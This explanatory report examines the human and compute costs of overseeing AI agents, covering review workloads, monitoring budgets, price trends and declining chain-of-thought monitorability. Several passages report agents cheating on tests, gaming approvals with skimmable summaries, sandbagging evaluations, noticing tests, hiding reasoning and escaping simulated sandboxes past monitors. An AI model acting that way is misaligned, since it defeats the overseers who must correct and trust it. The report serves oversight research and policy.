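An analyst who has to clear 1,000 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 29 seconds for each one. At 15 minutes each, the same analyst can handle 32. OpenAI's seven moderate alerts a day would leave plenty of time for careful work, but a false-positive rate that is only slightly too high can leave a team with 29 seconds per alert.

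Some alerts take time to settle, no matter who reviews them. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a possible compliance violation when a bank's agent signs up a client. The reviewer has to work out whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client, which takes far longer than half a minute.

To measure screeners' attention, airport X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into scans of real bags and record whether the screeners report them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research on this method and suggest planting known errors in agents' output to test the people who review it. Anthropic could have used such a test when its reviewers were dismissing correct flags on its training environments.

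A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches three of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, with 95% confidence. Reviewing those 20 cases at 15 minutes each takes five hours, a fifth of the day's reviewing for a team that spends a combined 25 hours a day on it. Without planted errors, though, the team may see so few real ones that it never finds out how many it misses.

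### Checking finished work

Programmers normally check each other's changes before adding them to shared code, and agents have increased the number of changes. At Anthropic, each engineer now makes 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as in December 2025. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing commits would need about 25 hours to review five times as many with the same care. To stay within five hours, the engineer would have to cut a ten-minute review to two minutes.

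Wilmers and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. Park (2026) describes their method in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of their report. The researchers compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had committed to the same directory in the same month. They measured how much of the code was deleted within 90 days or removed in bug fixes, and how often changes were reversed. They also counted signs of hasty work, such as notes marking unfinished code. Rates of deletion and reversal were similar for agents and people.

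This comparison is fairly careful because it controls for differences between engineers and between parts of the code. However, engineers may give agents the easier tasks. The measures also depend on someone noticing a flaw, so code that nobody has looked at closely can score very well. If commits rise fivefold and the rate of reversals stays the same, the number of reversals also rises about fivefold.

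Removing permission prompts can add to the work of reviewing results. Anthropic found that, at business customers that adopted automatic mode, the people using it submit about 25% more pull requests. Suppose a developer goes from eight a week to ten, and each takes a colleague 20 minutes to review. Answering 480 permission prompts at five seconds each would take as long as the extra 40 minutes of reviewing. The company probably gets better oversight from the reviews than from the prompts, but it shouldn't expect the total human time to fall.

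Experienced developers already take shortcuts when they check agents' work, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study cited by Mitchell and colleagues. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or cheats on its tests, two kinds of misbehaviour that monitoring is supposed to catch.

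### What Anthropic's "meta-work" figure measures

Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for agents' output. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and 19 in the research organisation. These figures cover interactive sessions that employees started, including the combined time of subagents working in parallel but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes.

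*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, objects that if the clock runs overnight, an employee who goes home to sleep counts as a bottleneck. Employees also weren't necessarily reviewing during the wait, and might have been in a meeting or working with another agent.

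If employees could answer instantly, the agents could do up to five times as much work in the same elapsed time, and the employees would have up to five times as much output to check.

The most quoted finding is that "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, over a period that Neely gives as six months. An automatic classifier sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries into those about the work itself and those about managing agents. Meta-work included writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing for other agents, building dashboards and monitors, and documenting ways of working. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%.

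Random variation in the sample is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Even if only 200 of the 2,000 summaries came from the beginning of the period and 200 from the end, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, well below the 12-point rise. Mistakes by the classifier are harder to rule out, since a single line may not reveal what a session was for.

The 22% figure is a share of sessions rather than working hours, so a one-minute question counts as much as a session that takes all afternoon. It excludes checking that employees do outside Claude, such as reading a colleague's pull request, and includes work that has little to do with oversight, such as writing instructions that help an agent format a document.

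The rise in meta-work could mean that people will spend less time checking later. Hochstein mentions employees who had one agent sort requests from others or review another agent's output. Setting this up counts as meta-work, but it may save many hours of reading. Still, if total sessions doubled while the share rose from 10% to 22%, the number of meta-work sessions would have risen 4.4-fold. Anthropic's employees evidently find managing agents worth a growing amount of effort, although the figure doesn't show how much of it goes into catching misbehaviour.

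### Whether overseeing agents wears people out

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents makes people worse at overseeing them, partly because it strains their attention. Users have to judge a long, technical record that grows faster than they can read it, while also finishing their own task. The agent keeps asking for approval, nearly all of its requests are harmless, and users eventually approve them without reading.

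People who hand their work over to an agent also get less practice at it, so they become less able to spot the agent's mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasions when they have to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse. If a developer trains an agent to get more approvals from its users, the agent could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries instead of doing better work, because a tired user may approve such a summary as readily as careful work. They present this as a potential feedback loop. It's plausible, but they don't measure whether it happens.

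There is now good evidence, including Anthropic's trial, that reviewers' attention declines as they work. But testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so tiredness can't be the main reason they missed them. Breaks and shorter shifts might keep reviewers catching 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%, which would still be very poor. The way Claude Code presents single commands, with little to make a dangerous one stand out, may matter more than how long the reviewer has been working.

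The evidence for the claim about skill comes mostly from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, an observational study of doctors who examine the bowel. Other changes at the hospitals could therefore account for part of any decline. They also cite Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), *Your brain on ChatGPT*, as initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. Checking an agent is a different task from writing an essay, and you can't infer from brain connectivity how many errors someone will catch.

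A field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how recruiters' work changes as the quality of their AI assistance improves. The HBS AI Institute concludes from it that the combined performance of people and AI may not improve in step with the AI's accuracy. A company that buys a better agent could therefore gain less than it expects if its reviewers rely on the agent and put in less effort.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, while a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn to oversee them. Claude Code users have adapted, mostly by writing rules and switching off prompts, which saves them time but doesn't make them better at catching dangerous commands.

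Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would make oversight more expensive. They want reviewers to practise their underlying work regularly without AI, rotate between tasks and take enforced breaks. If a company needs 31 people to do 250 hours of review a day, it would need 39 if each spent one day a week practising. Mitchell and colleagues also want someone who doesn't benefit from an agent's work to approve it, which often rules out the user. Tracking how carefully people review could show when they need a break, but they acknowledge that it is also workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse.

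### Fewer requests and better summaries

Other proposals could let reviewers oversee more work in the same hours. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting agents do more within fixed limits, having software check whatever doesn't need human judgement, and grouping related actions for review. Neely similarly recommends fewer approval requests, a short list of actions that the system never approves automatically, and a second check by a different system.

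An automatic check can greatly reduce the number of requests that people have to review. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code's automatic mode, the classifier blocked an action in about 10% of sessions. Without the check, 1,000 sessions a day with 60 prompts each would give people 60,000 prompts to review. At Gusto's rate, the classifier would block an action in about 100 of those sessions, and the agent can usually find another approach without involving anyone.

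Testers in Anthropic's trial missed most dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, so the trial gives only limited support for expecting people to do well with the requests that remain. If a person who caught 17% of dangerous commands reviewed every command the classifier blocked, the system would stop about 15% of dangerous commands instead of 89%. People would probably look harder at a command that came with a warning, but the trial didn't test this. Until someone does, it's safer to let the agent look for another approach than to ask the user whether to overrule the classifier.

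People may be better at judging larger pieces of work. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A user can compare a plan with what they wanted, which is easier than working out what a shell command does. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, because the user may prefer a different solution. The agent also might not follow a plan that the user approves.

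Agents also need to indicate how urgent their requests are. Hochstein quotes an engineer at Anthropic who compared agents to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. A person who gets ten equally alarming messages has to open all ten to find the one that matters. Reliably ranking the messages by urgency would save time, but a ranking error could leave the serious message at the bottom.

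In the *EviSearch* experiment on clinical trial data, targeted checks fixed about 2.7 times as many errors as the same number of random checks, which is more direct evidence that it helps to choose cases well. However, the agents in that experiment weren't trying to hide anything.

Summaries save even more time. If a model reduces the 400,000-token record to 10,000 tokens, a person can read the result in 30 minutes instead of 20 hours. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can lead people to trust an agent too much. A reviewer who first reads that the agent fixed the bug may look at the evidence with that conclusion in mind.

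Having reviewers commit to their own view first may help. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which Mitchell and colleagues draw on, found that making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion can reduce overreliance. Such steps take extra time, and users may dislike them. A company could compare the options by giving three groups of reviewers the same number of hours and the same runs with planted errors, then measuring how many errors each group catches per hour. One group would answer every prompt, another would see only selected actions, and a third would read summaries with links to the original record.

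### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Srikumar and Nguyen note that people must be able to oversee these systems "effectively". As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the requirements, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs and intervene. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it's wrong.

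Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest.

The oversight duty in Article 14 depends on what a system is for, whatever its volume. A bank's credit agent can be high-risk even if it handles ten applications a day, while an agent that fixes ordinary software bugs would usually fall outside the duty however many runs it does. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and no minimum share that people must read. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a camera. Two people generally have to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, so the human hours grow in proportion to the number of matches.

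For other systems, volume affects whether oversight works in practice. Suppose a bank's agent makes recommendations on 2,000 loan applications a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 333 hours, a full day's work for 42 people. At 30 seconds each, the reviews would take 17 hours, which two people could just about manage. Either way, the bank could say that a person had approved every decision. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for containing little about whether overseers can realistically do what is asked of them at each decision.

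The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, so the bank could instead have people spend ten minutes on each of the most doubtful 10% of applications. That would take 33 hours of work a day, or about four people, and would probably catch more errors than having two people spend 30 seconds on every application. The bank would still need to check a random sample of the rest.

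## Trends in agent output, prices and oversight spending

The bank with four reviewers would need 40 if its agent handled ten times as many applications and the bank kept the same rules. At the companies that use agents most, output now grows tenfold in less than a year.

### How much more agents produce

METR, which investigated the July incident, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It estimates how long each test task would take a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the longest horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra forecast that month that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth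 of Human Work*, reports that in METR's November update GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

These estimates are rough. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks to test on and often had to guess how long they would take a person. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes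 to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

An operator also can't tell from a longer horizon how much text there will be to check, since an agent might do a week's work in 200 steps or in 5,000. There seems to be no public data series on tokens per task for 2026, although a monitoring budget depends on that number more than on any other. The closest substitutes are records of what people ask agents to do and how much the agents write.

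OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agent output. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts the rise at 56-fold for researchers, 27-fold for engineers and 13-fold for legal staff. Part of the rise comes from people switching from a chatbot to agents, which they can do only once, so another 50-fold increase is unlikely in the next seven months.

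The tasks also got bigger. By May, about a quarter of the individual Codex users in OpenAI's sample had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours, nearly ten times the share at the start of the year. A model estimated these durations from the transcripts, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

People also run more agents at once. During one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users inside OpenAI had five or more agents working at the same time at some point, and only 10.7% never had more than one. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran two at once. Use varies widely even within OpenAI. On a typical day in June, the median employee's agents ran for a combined total of about 2.5 hours, while the agents of an employee at the 99th percentile ran for about 71 hours.

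Spending on agents has grown faster than the time they run. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per human working day, and the median researcher used over $600 of agent computation a day at list prices. In October the figures were 5.7 days and $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives a top figure of $23,000 a day.

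Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that list prices don't reveal what OpenAI pays to run its own models. The fourfold rise in two months may also partly reflect a move to more expensive models, which raises the bill without adding text.

Runtime gives a better idea of how much checking is involved. If an agent takes a step every half-minute and each step adds 2,000 tokens, 5.7 agent-workdays produce about 11 million tokens of record per researcher per day. Sonnet 5.5 could read that once for $22, while a person would need about 550 hours. Agents that spend hours waiting for experiments to finish would produce less, but the record would have to be about one-seventieth as long for one person to read it all in a working day.

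### What falling prices do to the bill

Computation is getting cheaper at a similar pace. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

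Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 runs a day like the 200-step example, and a year later they do 100,000. The monitor flags 1% of runs throughout, and people spend 15 minutes on each flagged run, at $80 an hour. The company can have Sonnet 5.5 read every record once, then switch a year later to an equally capable model at a thirteenth of the price. Or it can always use the most capable monitor available, starting with Fable 5.2. The table assumes that the best model a year from now will cost as much per token as the best one today.

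| Per day | Now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Monitor of fixed ability | $8,000 | $6,200 |
| Monitor kept at the frontier | $32,000 | $320,000 |
| Reviewers' hours | 25 | 250 |
| Reviewers' wages | $2,000 | $20,000 |

The bill for the fixed monitor falls by about a quarter, because 10 divided by 13 is 0.77. But the company's total bill rises from $10,000 to about $26,000, because the reviewers have ten times as much work and their wages haven't fallen. Over the year, the reviewers' share of the total bill grows from a fifth to three-quarters.

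The frontier monitor brings no savings, and many operators choose something close to it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical to have one frontier agent monitor another. If the company's agents also stay at the frontier and cost $12 a run, the monitoring overhead stays at 27% while the bill goes up tenfold. With the fixed monitor, overhead drops from 7% to 0.5%, but a year-old level of ability may no longer be enough to check the newest agents.

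As a compromise, the company could keep its monitor a year behind its agents, as a developer might with a trusted monitor. At Epoch AI's rate of price decline, this costs a thirteenth as much as using a current frontier monitor. But the company has to upgrade the monitor whenever it upgrades the agents, so the ratio stays the same and the bill still grows tenfold, from about $2,500 a day to $25,000. Falling prices reduce the cost of monitoring over time only if the company lets the monitor fall further and further behind the agents.

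The monitoring bill also depends on whether the extra output comes from more runs or longer ones. If each run becomes ten times longer and the monitor re-reads everything at every step, the bill would still be nearly eight times as high after a 13-fold price cut, even if the records fitted in a prompt.

Epoch AI's figure is probably optimistic for monitoring. It measures the cost of reaching a benchmark score, and a small new model that matches a large old one on science questions may not match it at finding one odd command in 400,000 tokens. In OpenAI's October tests, the weakest of three models from the same generation flagged about a quarter as many of the recorded incidents for urgent response as the strongest. An operator should test a cheaper model on planted attacks before switching to it, even if its benchmark scores are the same.

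### Whether each run is getting harder to check

The projection above also assumes that a monitor of fixed ability will keep catching the same share of bad runs. AISI has been testing whether this is likely. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight might erode. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of models before release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of those properties are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, gives the numbers.

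AISI tested models on maths problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached only about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside estimate covering a wider set of tasks, puts the figure between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. It cites AISI's maths figure as 30 minutes, so the exact number is uncertain, though the jump is clear. In an earlier study on the same tasks, with data up to April 2026, the median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

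A monitor that reads the chain of thought can't detect this kind of thinking. A student can plan quite a lot in forty minutes, although skill at maths problems may not carry over to planning a theft.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because AISI told the models to do this, the results don't show how often they would do it unprompted. Models have improved quickly, since as recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading reasoning models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning.

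In a third experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alert. The share was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unidentified newer model code-named DERWENT. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated series of actions.

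Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the episodes in which it tried to, but it refused to try in 64% of episodes, so the rate across all episodes was about 16%. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure predicts what customers will see. The 45% figure is still the better measure of the threat a monitor faces, because an agent that has decided to escape won't refuse to try.

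In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. These behaviors make planted attacks a less informative measure of what monitors miss. More realistic tests cost more to build, and the operator may need a new one for each generation of agents.

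AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

The developers' own reports are consistent with this. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI says the same of GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol, and it could underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and concludes from this that the risk is largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

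OpenAI also judges Astra to be better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, so reviewers have about half as much work. The flag count is weak evidence of better behaviour by itself, because Astra's misbehaviour may be harder to detect. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, it would flag Astra half as often even if both misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's other alignment tests do point to a real improvement.

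There is some reason to expect the trend to continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) looked for its causes at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. Models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better after their initial training or have certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. The earlier OpenAI study of two large reinforcement learning runs found little lasting change in monitorability, but the findings are compatible because a model can gain the ability to control its reasoning without using it. The November paper calls its measures imperfect proxies but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

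### Reading less and catching less

An agent that writes less reasoning is cheaper to monitor, counting only the cost of reading its output. In the 200-step example, the agent's actions and reasoning total 100,000 tokens. If the agent cut its reasoning from 300 tokens per step to 100, a monitor that reads both would read 60,000 tokens, and its bill would fall by 40%.

The table uses assumed catch rates to show what might happen at a company with 10,000 such runs a day, one of which is bad. Sonnet 5.5 is the monitor in the first two columns. In the last column, the company switches to Fable 5.2, which reads the whole record, including tool results.

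| | Full reasoning | Shorter reasoning | Shorter reasoning, stronger monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read per run | 100,000 | 60,000 | 360,000 |
| Monitoring cost per day | $2,000 | $1,200 | $28,800 |
| Share of bad runs caught | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Cost per bad run caught | $2,500 | $3,000 | $36,000 |

If the company does nothing, its monitoring gets cheaper, but the share of bad runs it misses rises from 20% to 60%. That rise would not appear in its accounts. Returning to the old catch rate costs 24 times what the company now pays for monitoring. Under other assumptions the cost increase could be much smaller, and an activation probe that still worked on the new agent might avoid most of it. The company could also pay the monitorability tax and use an agent that writes more down.

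Agents' reasoning can also become less legible without getting shorter. The cost of reading it then stays the same, but the monitor may need more reasoning to interpret it, and a human reviewer may need an hour per case instead of 15 minutes. That increase alone would raise human review time from 25 hours a day to 100.

### Two expectations about who does the work

OpenAI hopes that models will do much of the extra work. In its September report, the company argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and that more capable models could help defend against dangerous agents and develop new protections. If models did most of the work of securing and checking other models, safeguards could grow with the agents rather than with the number of people a company can hire.

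Agents are improving quickly at research and engineering. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the gain may come from better choices of task. Evidence from monitoring is also encouraging, since Anthropic's classifier caught many more dangerous commands than the company's paid testers did.

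Agents are weakest at judgement. Faisal reports that no model met METR's bar on judgement-heavy work, and the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report also criticised agents' research judgement. Cases reach the top of a staged review because simpler checks couldn't settle them, so they are the ones agents handle worst. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention.

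Work done by agents also has to be checked. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematicians can look for a wrong sign, and computers can check a formal proof. A new monitoring method designed by an agent is much harder to verify, particularly if other agents will later have an incentive to evade it.

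In the same September report, OpenAI says it can't assume that safety will keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, went further. Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on reading chains of thought is "progressively diminishing", and that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress in general. He also thinks the need for defensive systems is the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular, and it is at least a gamble, because the defences have to be ready before the models that make them necessary.

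Google DeepMind expects more capable agents to need costlier measures because they could get better at evading detection. Shah and Flynn think agents could do this by recognising when someone is monitoring them and by reasoning without visible text.

When Shah and Flynn published this in June, they based it on an argument about what capable agents could do. AISI's results have since supported the part about evasion. The forty minutes of maths done without written working is reasoning without visible text, and agents considered that they might be in a test in 96% of episodes, which is close to what Shah and Flynn meant by oversight awareness.

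The cost of oversight is less certain because it depends on which safeguards the agents need. Having Sonnet 5.5 read a 200-step run before every action costs about six times as much as having it read the run once at the end. The increase is much smaller if only irreversible actions need to be checked in advance. Inspecting a model's internal activity could cost almost nothing with a probe, or a great deal if investigators have to study each new model for weeks.

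The two companies' expectations can both come true because they concern different monitoring costs. Having models do more of the checking would hold down human hours, but the checks could still use more computation on every run. A company could then have a huge computing bill even with a small review team.

### The missing budgets

None of the three companies appears to have published how much it spends on monitoring each year or how many people review its agents' alerts. OpenAI comes closest, with an estimate that its internal monitoring system uses 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. It also says that monitoring customers' tool-using Astra agents has a "significant compute cost".

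If the 20% applied to the median researcher's coding agents, monitoring them would have cost about $120 a day at list prices in August and $480 in October. Monitoring spending would then have grown in proportion to output. But OpenAI published the percentage only once, in August, and hasn't said whether it still holds or what it was before the July incident, so a trend can't be established.

Outsiders can't tell from a single percentage whether oversight is keeping up. For example, two companies could both start with monitoring overhead of 20% and see their agents' output grow tenfold in a year while computing prices stayed the same. One kept its overhead at 20% and increased its number of reviewers tenfold. The other spent the same amount as the year before, so its overhead fell to 2%, and hired nobody. Both could truthfully announce that they monitor all internal use of their agents. Without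 spending and headcount figures for at least two dates, outsiders can't tell which of the two a given company resembles. They also can't work out how many alerts each reviewer handles.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a scheme that could fill part of the gap. Companies would log the processor hours and type of every workload, with monitoring as one of the types, and publish a summary. The scheme is meant to verify that companies are slowing down capabilities research, so the summary might not list monitoring separately. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the error could be larger than everything a company spends on monitoring.

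A log of all workloads would also record work that moves between models. When OpenAI tightened its restrictions on Astra in August, the computing allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% within a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. The agents kept working, mostly on models with lighter restrictions. A monitoring budget for Astra alone would have shrunk that week, though there was almost as much activity to oversee.

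Even a complete log of processor hours would leave out the work of human reviewers. To account for that work, a company would also have to publish how many reviewers it had, how many alerts they received and how long they spent on each one.
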